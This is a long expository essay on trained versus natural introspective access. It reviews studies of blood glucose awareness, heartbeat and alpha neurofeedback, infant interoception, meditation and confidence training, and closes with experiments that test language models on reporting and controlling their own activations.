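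The skill fades without practice. In *Long-Term Follow-Up Evaluation of Blood Glucose Awareness Training* (1994), Cox and colleagues followed up 28 people who had trained four to five years earlier and 13 who had been in control groups. Half of the trained people first kept the diary again for two weeks. Everyone then estimated and measured their glucose at least 50 times in daily life. Those who had just kept the diary recognised 85% of their very low readings, compared with 50% for the other trained people and 43% for the controls. People with more symptoms tended to make better estimates, which suggests they were using their symptoms as well as their knowledge of what they had eaten.

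The trained people also had fewer car crashes, at 6.8 per million miles against 29.8, but only about four trained drivers and five control drivers reported any crashes. Some of the self-reports were also false. A hand-held computer recorded the time between each estimate and the entry of the true value, and five of the 41 people were regularly too quick to have done a blood test in between. When questioned, they admitted that they had measured first or made the numbers up. Studies that rely on paper diaries can't detect these false entries.

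The 2005 trial used paper diaries. Schachinger and colleagues randomly assigned people in Switzerland and Germany to the training or to a self-help group with a doctor, and analysed results for 111 of them.

| Measure | Trained: before | Trained: 7–12 months after | Self-help: before | Self-help: 7–12 months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low readings recognised | 53% | 65% | 54% | 48% |
| High readings recognised | 45% | 54% | 39% | 38% |
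| Severe episodes per person in six months | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Trained people recognised more high readings as well as more low ones, and did better on an overall measure that subtracts dangerous mistakes from accurate estimates. This suggests that they weren't just saying "low" more often. The drop in severe episodes is impressive, but the trained group had eight meetings and weekly homework, while the self-help group had three meetings and no homework. The researchers also left out 27 people who missed too many sessions or follow-up assessments.

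Other results are less favourable. Schachinger and colleagues mention an earlier European study in which people recognised low glucose only marginally better after the original course, which focused on internal cues. *Impaired awareness of hypoglycemia* (2026) cites a finding of negligible benefit for detecting low glucose. Iqbal and Heller (2017), in *The role of structured education in the management of hypoglycaemia*, criticise earlier trials for not reporting how many severe episodes people had before training.

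These patients may introspect that they can't concentrate or that they feel irritable, but they then infer, rather than introspect, that their glucose is low. The symptoms are good evidence because low glucose helps to cause them. A patient can also reach that conclusion without introspection, by reasoning from an injection and a missed lunch. Later versions of the course teach both methods, so the scores don't show how much each contributed to the improvement. One measure in the 2005 trial covered symptoms alone. By their own estimate, trained people now noticed symptoms at a slightly higher glucose level, about 3.4 millimoles per litre instead of 3.1, but by the second follow-up the difference from the self-help group was no longer significant.

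In Ciampolini and Bianchi's *Training to estimate blood glucose and to form associations with initial hunger* (2006), patients spent seven weeks learning to link their hunger before meals with readings from a glucose meter. Their estimates of their blood glucose then correlated strongly with the measured values (0.82), while an untrained group's estimates hardly did (0.10). But the trained patients could also have based their estimates on how long ago they last ate, since weeks of readings would teach them what their glucose tends to be after a given number of hours.

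### Telling the explanations apart

The most direct way to test whether a trainee depends on a cue is to remove it. In alpha training, experimenters can remove the timing cue by making the wait before a prompt unrelated to the answer. For glucose, they can set a patient's level with a drip without revealing it, so that knowing about meals and injections no longer helps. Patients who still recognise low glucose must be using something in their bodies or minds.

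Removing possible cues can go too far, however, because every sense works through a chain of causes, and breaking that chain stops the perception. When Khalsa and colleagues numbed Roger's chest, he stopped feeling his heart, but we don't conclude that he had only been reading a cue from his skin. Something is a mere cue if it can vary independently of the target in ordinary circumstances.

In a better test, therefore, the experimenter changes the state while leaving the suspected cue unchanged, and also produces the cue without the state. People's reports should follow the state if they sense it, or the cue if they rely on that instead. For example, a patient who recognises low glucose only by trembling should also report it when too much coffee makes them tremble. For the heart, researchers can use a pacemaker to change the rate without telling the patient. Murphy and Bird cite a 1999 study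 of pacemaker patients by Windmann and colleagues among the evidence that heartbeat counts depend largely on what people believe about their heart rate.

This is harder with alpha, because most ways of changing it also change what the trainee is doing or seeing. Weak electrical stimulation of the scalp might work if the trainee couldn't feel it and received sham stimulation on other trials. If their answers followed the changes caused by the stimulation, knowledge of their own effort couldn't explain their accuracy. But the stimulation might also make them feel calmer, and they might then be introspecting the calm rather than the alpha.

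Transfer tests check whether a skill depends on the details of the training task. A trainee who has only learned which tone the experimenter counts as "in time" will fail a heartbeat test with different tones. Driving is a practical transfer test for glucose training, since nobody prompts drivers to estimate their glucose before setting off. But a cue present in both tasks will also transfer. If a tense muscle near the eye helps someone press the right button, it will also help them squeeze a ball at the right moment.

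The remaining test is based on the requirement that introspection work only on oneself. The experimenter gives an observer the same outside information that the trainee has, such as the prompt times, the earlier correct answers and the instructions, and asks the observer to predict the recording. If the observer does as well as the trainee, the trainee's score is no evidence of private access. Nisbett and Wilson used the same principle when they compared people's explanations with observers' guesses.

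*Accuracy of blood glucose estimation by children with IDDM and their parents* (Gonder Frederick, Snyder and Clarke, 1991) reports a rough version of this test in 19 families. (IDDM is an older name for type 1 diabetes.) The children, all under 12, and their parents each estimated the children's glucose four times a day. Both groups made serious errors as often as accurate estimates. The children's sensations don't seem to have given them much of an advantage over their parents, who couldn't feel the symptoms but could see their child and probably knew what the child had eaten.

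Frederick's group did something similar for alpha when it calculated the best score that timing alone could produce. People in the successful runs of 2012 scored far above that limit, so they had information that an observer who knew only the timing would lack. To identify that information, an experimenter could also give the observer recordings of the trainee's muscles, eye movements and breathing. If the observer then scored as well as the trainee, the trainee had probably been relying on bodily signs; otherwise, a mental sign such as calm or a clear picture would become the more likely explanation.

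## Does trained access differ in kind from access that develops naturally?

A trainee could pass all of these tests and still have learned the skill from an experimenter's feedback. People don't learn to notice pain or hunger that way, so one might call the trained skill artificial and doubt that it gives the same kind of access to one's own states.

### Four meanings of "artificial"

"Artificial" could refer to at least four differences:

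- An experimenter chose the category that the trainee learns to report.
- A machine decides which answers are correct.
- The learning takes hours instead of years.
- The skill serves no need outside the laboratory.

Trained access can also be useful in a person's own life. In blood glucose training, people use a meter to learn, over a few weeks, to report their glucose level. Doctors care about that level, but the skill may also help people avoid car crashes caused by low blood glucose.

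The fact that an experimenter chose the category is a poor reason to think that trained access differs in kind. Children also learn categories such as "hungry" and "jealous" from caregivers who supply the words. Many generations have used these words, though, and a word for a feeling that nobody could pick out would probably have fallen out of use. Kamiya took "alpha" from an electrode trace without knowing whether it matched anything people could notice, which made the training less likely to succeed. If the training does succeed, the trainee has found something to notice, regardless of who chose the category.

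Parents, too, may overrule a child's report about themselves, saying "You're not hungry, you're bored" on the basis of the child's face and the time of the last meal. But adults gradually stop making these corrections, and a grown person's word about their own pain usually settles the matter. An alpha trainee never gains that authority, because their answers are still checked against the recording on the thousandth trial. This may be a difference in kind, but it lies in how other people treat the answers, not in how the trainee arrives at them.

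Learning time is a matter of degree, and alone it is weak evidence of a difference in kind, since someone may learn to recognise an oncoming migraine after two or three attacks. Longer practice might still make a judgment faster, steadier or less dependent on one situation, and experimenters can measure these effects directly.

The lack of any use outside the laboratory is harder to dismiss. Hunger leads people to eat and pain makes them pull away, but nothing in ordinary life depends on knowing one's alpha activity. Some philosophers think that what a state represents depends on what it is for, so they could see this as a difference in kind.

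### Does it matter how the skill came about?

Imagine a woman who has always been able to feel her heartbeat at rest and a man who learned to do it from feedback. Each beat now produces the same sensation in both of them, through the same nerves, and leads to the same judgment. They make the same mistakes, and numbing the same patch of skin would affect them equally. The argument that origin is irrelevant is short:

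1. What someone can tell about their own state now depends on the mechanism they have now.
2. The man and the woman have the same mechanism.
3. So they have the same access, however they came by it.

We reason like this about other skills. Nobody thinks that a person who took swimming lessons at forty swims only artificially.

The argument doesn't show that real trainees are like the man in the example. Someone who learned their heart rate from a screen and now estimates a count uses a different mechanism from someone who feels each beat. How a person acquired a skill can therefore be evidence about its mechanism, even if the history itself makes no difference.

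The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske would dispute the first step. A brain state may carry information about many things, but they hold that it represents only what it has the function of indicating. For Millikan, who set out her theory in a 1984 book, a thing's function depends on its history. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. By the same reasoning, two people with identical mechanisms could have states that represent different things if those mechanisms had different histories.

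Donald Davidson's 1987 thought experiment shows how far this view goes. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, assembles an exact copy of a man. The copy clutches its chest and says "my heart is pounding". On Millikan's view, nothing inside the copy yet represents a heart, because nothing in its past gave its states a function. Many philosophers find this so hard to believe that they count it against the theory, but Millikan and Dretske accept it.

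Even if they are right, people who learned from feedback are in a much better position than the copy, because they have a relevant history. In a 1988 book, Dretske gave learning a central role. Suppose an animal in discrimination training gets food for pressing a lever when a tone sounds. Some state of its brain indicates the tone, and the reward gives that state control over the pressing because of what it indicates. From then on, the state has the function of indicating the tone. If some state of a trainee's brain goes along with alpha, and hearing "correct" gives that state control over the answer "A", that state acquires the function of indicating alpha in the same way. It doesn't matter that alpha is useless elsewhere, because the reward was given in the laboratory.

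However, the reward strengthens whatever raises the score, so a trainee may come to rely on a tense muscle near the eye. It is then unclear whether the resulting brain state represents muscle tension or alpha. Philosophers have long debated a similar question about frogs, which snap at flies but also at other small, dark, moving things. One could say that the trainee's state represents alpha, because alpha determined the reward, or that it represents the tension, because the trainee's nerves detect it. Neither answer settles whether the trainee is introspecting.

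The theories of Millikan and Dretske give no general reason to rank trained access below natural access. But they make it important that the equipment works, because a trainee's answer gets its function from a recording, whereas hunger gets its function from leading people to food when they need it. If the electrodes picked up muscle activity instead of alpha waves, the training would teach the person to indicate muscle activity.

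### Learning to be conscious

The psychologist Axel Cleeremans, who with Muñoz-Moldes classified neurofeedback by what people know about it, holds that the brain has to learn to be conscious. In 2007 he defined consciousness as "the brain's theory about itself", which the brain develops by dealing with the world and with its own activity. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, a review, describes this as the radical plasticity thesis. A brain first forms representations of the world, which vary in strength and in how long they last. It then learns metarepresentations, which give it information about those first representations. On this view, a person has experiences only because their brain has learned about its own representations.

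*The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* illustrates a later version with a child who is afraid of something at school. The child complains of a stomach ache that isn't there, stays at home and feels less afraid. The child need not be aware of doing this or know why it works, and the habit can continue for as long as it helps. Once it has unwelcome results, such as an irritated parent, it becomes useful for the brain to model what it is doing. In this change, which psychologists call redescription, knowledge that had only guided an action takes a form the person can use for other purposes.

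On this account, the people in the betting experiment had reached only the first stage. A brain state influenced their choices slightly, but they had not redescribed it as a fact about themselves. An alpha trainee who can only say "A" when a bell rings may be at the same stage. A trainee who could use the same knowledge in a new task, without further feedback, would be past it. If the account is right, everyone's access to their own mind is a product of training, and trained and natural access differ mainly in how far the learning has gone.

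Some objections come from research on sequence learning. In a typical experiment, people press keys to match lights that follow a hidden repeating order. They get faster without noticing the order, and some can later describe it. *The Emergence of Explicit Knowledge in a Serial Reaction Time Task* contrasts two explanations. On single-system views, which include earlier work by Cleeremans, the same knowledge becomes conscious as it grows stronger. On multiple-system views, conscious knowledge requires a different form of processing or comes from a separate learning system, so strength alone is not enough. If so, many more trials might strengthen an alpha trainee's habit without producing any awareness.

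Awareness may also come from surprise. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?* compares Cleeremans's theory with the unexpected event hypothesis, which is that people become aware of what they have learned after something unexpected makes them look for an explanation. An alpha trainee who has been right ten times in a row might wonder why, and only then discover that their mind goes quiet before each "A". This awareness would come from investigating their own success rather than from gradual redescription.

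Another worry is that metarepresentation is too easy to achieve if one state only has to track another, since every layer in a multilayer network responds to the one before it. *Meta-representations as representations of processes* proposes that a metarepresentation should represent the process that turns an input into an output, not just the resulting state. By that standard, a brain state that goes up and down with alpha would not count as a metarepresentation, however accurate the trainee's answers were.

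Even if Cleeremans is right, "training" covers two different things. The child with the stomach ache learned from the consequences of their own behaviour, without anyone comparing their reports with a recording. The thesis also requires that people learn to introspect, but some of that ability might be innate, and studies of babies are relevant to that question.

### What babies notice

Babies can't report a heartbeat, but researchers can measure how long they look at something. In *Neurobehavioral evidence of interoceptive sensitivity in early infancy* (2017), Maister, Tang and Tsakiris showed 29 five-month-olds an animated character that bounced with a sound. On some trials it bounced in time with the baby's heart, and on others 10% faster or slower. The character stayed on the screen for at least five seconds, and for up to 20 if the baby kept watching. The babies looked for about a second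 longer when the bouncing was out of time with their heart. The difference was 0.4 standard deviations, and one at least this large would occur by chance about three times in a thousand if the timing had no effect.

*Infants' interoception is associated with eye contact in dyadic social interactions* found the same preference in another group of babies, while their mothers preferred images in time with their own heartbeats. In *Respiratory and cardiac interoceptive sensitivity in the first two years of life*, Tünte, Hoehl and colleagues (2025) expected to confirm the babies' preference at other ages but found the reverse.

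| Study | Age | Babies | Looking time, in time with heart | Looking time, out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maister and colleagues | 5 months | 29 | 4.2 s | 5.2 s |
| Tünte and colleagues | 3 months | 53 | 6.1 s | 5.3 s |
| Tünte and colleagues | 9 months | 52 | 7.0 s | 5.5 s |
| Tünte and colleagues | 18 months | 28 | 6.9 s | 6.4 s |

When the researchers combined 135 sets of measurements from 125 babies, they found a significant preference for images in time with the heart (p = 0.011). The evidence at three months was weak, and the difference at 18 months was not significant. A similar test with breathing found a significant preference at nine months, but not across all ages.

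A preference in either direction would show that babies can tell the two kinds of trial apart, so the reversal alone is not a contradiction. But because of a technical error, every baby in the 2025 study saw the trials in the same order, starting with one in time with their heart. Babies get bored, so they may simply have looked longer at the earlier trials.

Weijs, Daum and Lenggenhager (2023), in *Cardiac interoception in infants*, balanced the order and found no clear preference among 31 babies aged five to seven months. When shapes blinked with a beep, 13 babies looked longer at the ones in time with their heart and 14 at the others. The babies looked longer at shapes with a beep than at silent ones (10.9 seconds against 9.1), so the measure could detect a preference. The results were too uncertain to rule out an effect as large as the one Maister and colleagues reported.

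Maister and colleagues also found that babies with a stronger preference, in either direction, had a larger electrical response in part of the brain to each heartbeat (a correlation of 0.52 in 22 babies). But Weijs and colleagues found no such relationship, also in 22 babies.

Even a reliable preference might have nothing to do with the heart. In *Measuring Cardiac Interoceptive Accuracy in Infancy*, Donaghy, Lisi and colleagues (2025) point out that the character in the 2017 study moved at a fairly constant speed when it followed the heart, but was sometimes faster and sometimes slower when it did not. A baby who likes variety would look longer at the out-of-time trials, and one who likes familiar things would do the opposite. They suggest triggering all the movements from the heartbeat and varying only the delay, with at least three delays, so that the speed is the same on every trial.

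A more recent preprint, *Behavioural and physiological evidence for the development of cardiac-exteroceptive integration*, reports that the ability emerges during the first year. The researchers found it only when the images coincided with the phase in which the heart contracts and pressure sensors in the arteries are active. Those sensors could plausibly be the source of the signal, but the finding doesn't resolve the disagreement between the earlier studies.

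Even if babies are sensitive to their heartbeat, they may have learned to be. At about 140 beats a minute, the average rate Maister and colleagues recorded, a five-month-old has had some 30 million heartbeats since birth to learn from. The babies also only looked longer at a cartoon, which is not a judgment about their hearts. Natural access may begin in the state that the betting experiment tried to produce in adults, in which a bodily signal affects behaviour before the person can report it.

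### Years of practice without correction

Most adults don't naturally learn to feel their heart beating at rest, as the tests in healthy adults showed. Perhaps they have never tried for long enough. Meditators are a useful comparison because many of them spend years attending to their bodies without feedback from a machine.

According to *Self-awareness, self-regulation, and self-transcendence (S-ART)*, Khalsa and colleagues tested Tibetan Buddhist and Kundalini meditators with more than 15 years of practice. The meditators judged whether tones coincided with their heartbeat and, in another test, with the pulse they felt at their wrist. They did no better than non-meditators on either test, but they rated their own performance higher and found the heartbeat task easier.

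Other comparisons mostly agree. *Preliminary evidence about the effects of meditation on interoceptive sensitivity* found no advantage for long-term meditators or for people who had completed a mindfulness course. *Psychophysiology of duration estimation in experienced mindfulness meditators and matched controls* found none in 22 meditators compared with 22 people of similar age, sex and education. Groups this small could miss a modest benefit. *The relationship between mindfulness and objective measures of body awareness* pooled many studies and found that mindfulness was associated with scores about 0.2 standard deviations higher on tests of body awareness in general. For heartbeat tests alone, the link was significant only after an adjustment for unpublished results.

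One explanation is that meditators rarely concentrate on their hearts. But they often concentrate on their breathing, and *Follow your breath* (2013) tested how well they perceive it. Participants had to detect a slight resistance to their breathing or compare different amounts of resistance. Meditators did no better overall than non-meditators.

Some evidence does suggest that training can improve bodily perception. In *From Self-Esteem to Selflessness*, nine months of contemplative training improved heartbeat counting more than repeated testing did. But the trained people may have scored better on this task without feeling any more beats than before. *Meditation expertise influences response bias and prestimulus alpha activity* notes that people generally rate their body awareness higher after a mindfulness course, and cites a study in which regular tai chi practitioners had a finer sense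 of touch than other people. However, people with a fine sense of touch may be more likely to keep up tai chi.

These results suggest that years of meditation don't reliably make people more accurate at sensing their heartbeats, although they may make people feel more accurate. Meditators get no feedback, so they have little chance of discovering that a sensation they take for their heartbeat is something else. Feedback doesn't guarantee improvement, though, as Rominger and colleagues' heartbeat trial showed.

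### Training people's confidence

Confidence is a better case than alpha waves or heartbeats for comparing trained and natural access. Feeling sure or unsure is a mental state, people have reported it all their lives, and it matters outside the laboratory. Experimenters can also check these reports against people's accuracy.

In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019) trained people online over eight sessions of 270 trials each. On every trial, people judged which of two images was brighter and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The program adjusted the brightness so that everyone got about 75% right. After every 27 trials, 29 people earned points for how well their confidence had matched their accuracy, while a control group of 32 earned points for the difficulty they had reached.

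The rule for scoring confidence treats each rating as a probability p of being right, from 0 for a rating of 1 to 1 for a rating of 4:

score = 1 − (accuracy − p)²

Here accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. People score highest when they are sure and right, or unsure and wrong. Before and after training, everyone did sessions without feedback. These included a memory test in which they chose which of two images they had seen before.

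The trained group's scores improved and the control group's got worse. The improvement was about as large on the memory test as on the brightness task. People seem able to apply what they learn about their own minds in one task to another, a kind of transfer that discrimination training has lacked.

But people can raise this score without getting better at telling when they are right. Someone who is right 75% of the time and always gives a rating of 2 will average 0.64. Switching to a constant rating of 3 raises the average to 0.81, and the same switch will raise the score on a memory test of similar difficulty. The trained group did become more confident as soon as training began.

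Carpenter and colleagues therefore also measured metacognitive efficiency, which discounts a general tendency to feel confident. It rose significantly in the trained group too (p = 0.015), and their simulations suggested that an increase in confidence alone would have lowered it. This was the only measure for which the data were inconclusive about whether the benefit carried over to memory.

Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, reanalysed the data and found that efficiency had jumped between the initial test and the first training session. From the first training session to the last, the trained group improved no more than the controls, so the gain didn't seem to come from more practice.

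Rouy and colleagues identified two other changes that came with the first training session. People began to earn rewards for their ratings, which can make them more confident. They also learned that the scale had a new meaning. Someone guessing between two images has a 50% chance of being right, so a rating of 1 would naturally mean "I'm guessing". Under the scoring rule, it meant "I'm certain I was wrong". Rouy and colleagues ran their own experiment with a rule in which the lowest rating stood for a 50% chance:

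| Confidence rating | 2019 score if right | 2019 score if wrong | 2022 score if right | 2022 score if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under the 2019 rule, ratings of 1 and 2 are worth choosing only when people think they have probably made a mistake, which rarely happens in a task like this. Trainees would do best to use mainly 3 and 4, and two ratings may be easier to use consistently than four. That could raise measured efficiency without improving insight.

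Efficiency did not improve under the new rule, with rewards in all ten sessions. The results were about six times more likely if the training had no effect than if it had one. This is moderate evidence, but only 18 of the 69 people who completed at least one session remained in the analysis, and Rouy and colleagues compared them with the control group from 2019 instead of recruiting a new one. A small benefit remains possible, but the original experiment is no longer a good reason to believe in it.

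A larger study also suggests that feedback changes how people use a confidence scale more easily than it changes what they know about their own accuracy. In *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, Haddara and Rahnev (2022) had 443 people judge whether a grid contained more Xs or Os and rate their confidence. About half were told after each trial whether they were right. Their ratings separated right answers from wrong ones no better than those of people without feedback. A second experiment followed 75 people through 3,500 trials over seven days, and feedback again made no difference to metacognitive sensitivity.

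Feedback made people's general level of confidence more realistic. In the first experiment, people who were better at the task were also more confident in the group that received feedback (a correlation of 0.27), but not in the group that didn't (0.006). The benefit disappeared when the same people went on to judge whether a grid had more red or blue circles.

The feedback was on the judgments, not the confidence ratings, so the result doesn't directly contradict Carpenter and colleagues. But people who are told they were wrong after a confident answer have the information they need to revise their sense of confidence, and thousands of trials did not help them tell their good answers from their bad ones.

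### Keeping, transferring and using the skill

If trained access is of a lesser kind, people should be able to do less with it. They might lose it once the feedback stops, be unable to use it in a new task, or ignore it when making other decisions.

The evidence on retention is patchy. The heartbeat trainees at Ulm lost their advantage within a week. Four to five years after glucose training, people recognised very low readings well only if they had recently practised with the diary again. Carpenter and colleagues held their final session without feedback at least a day after training ended, so it can't show what would remain after a month. Frederick's alpha trainees received feedback on their answers throughout, so their scores don't show whether they would keep the skill without it.

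Untrained access is not entirely stable either. Donaghy and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 40% of the variation in heartbeat scores reflects lasting differences between people, so someone who does well one day may do poorly on another. People with diabetes can stop noticing warning symptoms that they once noticed without training. People also get some feedback in ordinary life, since someone who mistakes thirst for hunger will still be thirsty after eating. A fair comparison of trained and untrained access would have to remove that feedback as well, which is hardly possible.

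Skills that develop without training can also fail to transfer. Untrained people's scores on different heartbeat tests often agree poorly, and scores for matching lights to heartbeats share only about 40% of their variation with scores for matching tones. The ability to judge one's own accuracy is somewhat more general. In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, people whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy in one task tended to show the same ability in others, though much of the variation was specific to each task.

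Transfer also doesn't show that what people have learned is true. In *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence*, researchers gave people manipulated feedback on one task and then tested them on a different one. The feedback changed people's confidence in the second task too, but not their accuracy, so a trained misjudgment of oneself can carry over as an insight would. Training may be more useful for children. In *Repeated Feedback Can Benefit Seven-Year-old's Uncertainty Monitoring in a Memory Task*, researchers trained seven-year-olds to judge how sure they were about pairs of animals and foods, then tested them on another memory task. They report that repeated feedback can help children monitor their uncertainty.

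Untrained confidence guides other decisions. In *Intention offloading*, people's judgments of their own memory were linked to whether they set reminders. *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting* tested whether training these judgments would change the decisions too. People predicted how well they would remember and then learned how accurate their predictions had been. This corrected their underconfidence, but they still set more reminders than was worthwhile, and their reminder setting did not differ significantly from that of an untrained group. They may have believed the new estimates but set the reminders anyway to save themselves the effort of remembering. Glucose training is more encouraging because the trained patients reported fewer car crashes, but they had also learned to reason about food and insulin.

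Nobody seems to have compared trained and untrained people who are equally accurate at sensing their heartbeat. Researchers could recruit people who naturally feel their heartbeat at rest, train others to match that group on one heartbeat test, and then stop all feedback. A month later, both groups would take a different test and use their heartbeat to make a new decision, such as when to rest during exercise. If the trained group did much worse, that would be evidence of a different mechanism. If the groups still matched, their access could differ in kind only on a theory like Millikan's, and even then the training might qualify as a suitable history.

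## The neurofeedback design applied to language models

Some tests that are nearly impossible with people are easy with a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. Researchers can copy a model, give each copy the same history and record all of its internal activity. Since 2025 they have applied the neurofeedback design to these models and have run into the same problem of cues.

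A model turns each word fragment into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list in a series of layers before it predicts the next fragment. These activations take the place of the brain recording. Most of these experiments use in-context learning, in which researchers put worked examples of a task into the prompt and the model continues the pattern. This leaves the model's weights, the numbers learned in its original training, unchanged.

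### Labels made from activations

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, worked with 1,200 short first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Their procedure had five steps:

1. They ran 600 of the sentences through a model and chose a direction in its activations. A direction is a list of weights, w, with one weight for each activation, much like the weights on voxels in the disc experiment.
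2. For each of the other 600 sentences, they averaged the activations over the sentence to get h, and calculated its position along the direction, a = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ.
3. They labelled a sentence 1 if its position was above the median and 0 if it was below, so that guessing would score about 50%.
4. They put up to 256 labelled sentences into a prompt, which described the label as a score of "the activation of your brain".
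5. They then gave the model a new sentence to label, or instructed it to imitate one of the two labels.

Labelling corresponds to discrimination training, and imitation corresponds to control training. In one version of the control task, the model wrote its own sentence. In the other, the researchers supplied the sentence and measured whether the activations shifted anyway.

One direction best separated acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. The others were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much activations vary along them, from the first, with the most variation, to the 512th, with very little.

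Llama-3.1-8B labelled new sentences more accurately when it had more examples. It did best on the morality direction, and better on early components than on late ones. A simple classifier applied directly to the activations was much more accurate, so the model's answers reflected only part of the information in its activations.

The researchers tested control in models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The morality direction was again the easiest to control. Shifts were larger in bigger models and in later layers, and much larger when the model wrote its own sentence. Prompts aimed at any of the tested components up to the 32nd moved that component more than they moved the average direction, but prompts aimed at the 128th or 512th did not. Li and colleagues conclude that a model can control a space of between 32 and 128 dimensions, far fewer than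 its activations have.

They also found that prompts aimed at an early component usually moved it less than prompts aimed at other directions did, which makes it doubtful that the models were aiming at the target at all. It is as if people trained to raise alpha raised it less than people trained to raise another rhythm.

### What a reader of the prompt could work out

Suppose the sentences labelled 1 are about helping people and those labelled 0 are about cheating them. Anyone who reads the prompt can guess the rule, label a new sentence and write another that fits, without seeing any activations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to both control tasks. A model that continues the pattern will write about kindness, and words about kindness produce activations on the "moral" side. Even when the researchers supply the sentence, the activations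 may reflect a kind sentence the model was about to produce.

The objection is weaker in this second case. A person who lowers their alpha by picturing a scene has still lowered it, and a model whose activations carry a plan for a different sentence has likewise changed them. But the result doesn't show that the model found the direction from its activations, because the meaning of the examples was enough to find it.

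Aoki and colleagues therefore require "strict privileged access". The model must be able to access the quantity through its internal state, which encodes it, while an observer who knows only the input and output texts must be unable to recover it reliably. This applies the observer test from the discussion of introspection to a machine. The meaning of the sentences is a cue here, like the timing of the prompts in alpha training or a known heart rate in heartbeat counting.

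Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, measured how much this cue could explain in the labelling task. They trained classifiers on the model's stored representations of the words, before any layer had combined them into a sentence. These classifiers predicted the labels for principal components about as well as the model did, and sometimes better. The researchers also shuffled the moral labels before calculating the morality direction, which still gives a real direction in the activations, but not one that matches anything a reader would notice. Accuracy then fell close to what a model would score by always giving the more common label.

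The classifier results show that the original scores are not evidence of private access. The shuffled-label results are weaker evidence that models lack private access, because a direction fitted to random labels probably captures little of the variation in the activations, and Li and colleagues had already found that models have difficulty reporting such directions.

A second team, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), tried to avoid the problem by choosing a subtler target. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, they gave models questions such as "What is the capital of France?" along with a false claim that the answer was New York. They measured how often they could decode the true and the false answer from the model's activations while it reasoned. They sorted these frequencies into low, middle and high, and gave the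 model 30 examples labelled with these levels. Singh and colleagues then trained a classifier on only the word representations of the question's subject and the false answer ("France" and "New York").

| Model and target | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy | Always giving the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, true answer | 46% | 50% | 42% |
| Llama, false answer | 54% | 55% | 57% |
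| Gemma, true answer | 48% | 57% | 42% |
| Gemma, false answer | 42% | 50% | 57% |

The models beat random guessing among three labels (33%), but the classifier did at least as well without any information about how the model had reasoned.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues have two better arguments. When the strengths differed between Llama and Gemma, each model predicted its own labels more accurately than the other's. This might be private access, but a model's own labels may also be easier to learn from examples because they follow distinctions its word representations already make. The researchers also changed the state without changing the text, by adding a representation of the false answer to Gemma's activations. The share of "high" labels for the false answer rose from 17% to 47%, which no one could have predicted from the text alone, while adding an unrelated answer made little difference.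 Singh and colleagues reply that the model might compute its label from its representation of the two answers, in which case changing the representation would change the label without any monitoring.

### A target that the text does not reveal

Aoki and colleagues redesigned the control task to resemble decoded neurofeedback in people. The prompt describes a game where the aim is the highest score, but the model must answer with the same fixed sentence every time. A decoder uses the activations during the sentence to estimate the probability p that the sentence is, for example, positive in tone. The score is 100p, rounded down, in one condition and 100 minus that number in another, so a p of 0.83 gives a score of 83 or 17. In a third condition the score is random. Each session has 50 rounds. After every round, the researchers also ask the model whether the sentence is positive or negative,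 in a side branch that does not affect the session.

The researchers tested two Llama and two Qwen models on tone, moral acceptability and truth, with about 250 sentences for each and decoders at five depths. The decoder's readings for tone and the share of "positive" answers rose over the rounds in all three conditions, including the random one. Alpha also rises over time in people who receive sham feedback. The useful comparison is therefore between rewarding high readings and rewarding low ones, as Kamiya had people alternate between raising and lowering alpha.

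In this comparison, 45 of 120 tests showed a significant difference in the rewarded direction after correction for the number of tests. Of these, 24 were for tone and only 8 for truth. One model, Qwen3-8B, accounted for 19, and the larger Qwen3-32B for 6. All the effects were small, at less than half a standard deviation for the activations. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a prompt stating that the score came from the model's activations, 38 results were significant.

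Forty-five significant results are far too many for chance, so the feedback had some effect, but the full results suggest that the effect was not control. Of the 120 tests, 60 concerned the activations themselves and 60 the model's answers. In 24 of the tests on activations, the readings moved significantly towards the rewarded side. In at least 11 others, they moved the wrong way by an amount that would occur by chance less than once in 100 tries.

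The scores may have acted as a cue. If a decoder initially reads a sentence as 70% positive, the conversation contains scores of around 70 in one condition and 30 in the other. High scores might make the activations more positive because they look like good news. This would resemble control when the initial reading was above 50 and the opposite of control when it was below 50. Researchers could check this by replaying the scores from one session in a session with a different sentence, as in sham feedback for people.

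Aoki and colleagues acknowledge that failing the task doesn't prove a model lacks the ability. The task may be harder for a model than the human version is for a person. A person in a scanner can count for a while, then think about food, and see which one makes the disc grow. The models had to output one fixed sentence, with no room to write down a plan, and their weights stayed the same. Only the growing list of scores could change their activations from round to round, so they had little chance to learn by trial and error.

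### Changing the state directly

Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic used a different design, in which the experimenter creates the state that the model has to report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls it concept injection. To get a pattern for "all caps", for instance, Lindsey recorded a model's activations for text in capital letters and subtracted those for ordinary text. Adding the pattern v to the activations h at one layer gives

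h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. The prompt explained that the experimenter might inject "thoughts" and asked whether the model detected one. The text was the same whether or not there was an injection, so a reader could not tell the two kinds of trial apart.

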